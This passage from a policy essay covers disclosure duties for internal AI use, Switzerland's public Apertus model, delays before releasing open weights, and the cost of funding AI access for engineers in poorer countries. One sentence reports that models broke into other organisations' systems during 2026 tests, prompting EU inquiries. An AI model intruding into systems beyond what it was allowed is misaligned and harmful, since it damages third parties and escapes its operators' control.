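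Disclosure of internal use is less ambitious and has already begun. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act imposes related duties. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

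The case may show how far the Act applies inside a company, because the Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, though the Commission says it has so far only requested information. Disclosure would make it harder to hide a large gap between internal and public models, but it would not stop anyone from misusing a model in secret.

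Switzerland has tried public ownership. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. By the usual estimate, training it took:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixteenth of 10²⁶, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Apertus gives Switzerland a model that no foreign government can withdraw, but the model is not near the frontier.

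A delay before publishing weights could be fairly short. In the hospital example, a 60-day delay would achieve as much as vetted access, provided the maker could use the hosted version in the meantime. Moonshot waited only 12 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out 64 days after a hosted model had reached the same level. With a 60-day delay, the gap would have been 112 days, leaving countries that rely on open weights nearly four months behind the frontier on release day instead of about two. China's government would have to impose the delay on Moonshot, and it supports open-source releases. A delay that bound only American developers would achieve little while the strongest open weights are Chinese.

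Poorer countries currently benefit most from open weights. Tse and colleagues stress that people can adapt them to languages and local needs that large developers neglect. Foster argues that companies open their models mainly as a competitive strategy, but that the rivalry can still spread technology to others. If that is right, the benefit could shrink whenever openness no longer helps a company compete, as may be the case for Alibaba.

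Direct help need not be expensive. Suppose a fund paid for one repair job of the size that costs $9 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, every working day, for 10,000 engineers:

$9 × 250 × 10,000 = $22.5 million a year

With Fable 5.2, the same work would cost $90 million. Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026, so a large developer or an aid agency could afford either sum. Paying for hosted access would make the engineers more productive but leave their country as dependent as before. Running an open-weight model on servers in the country would cost more and require trained staff, but the engineers could keep working if the funding or the foreign supplier's permission ended.
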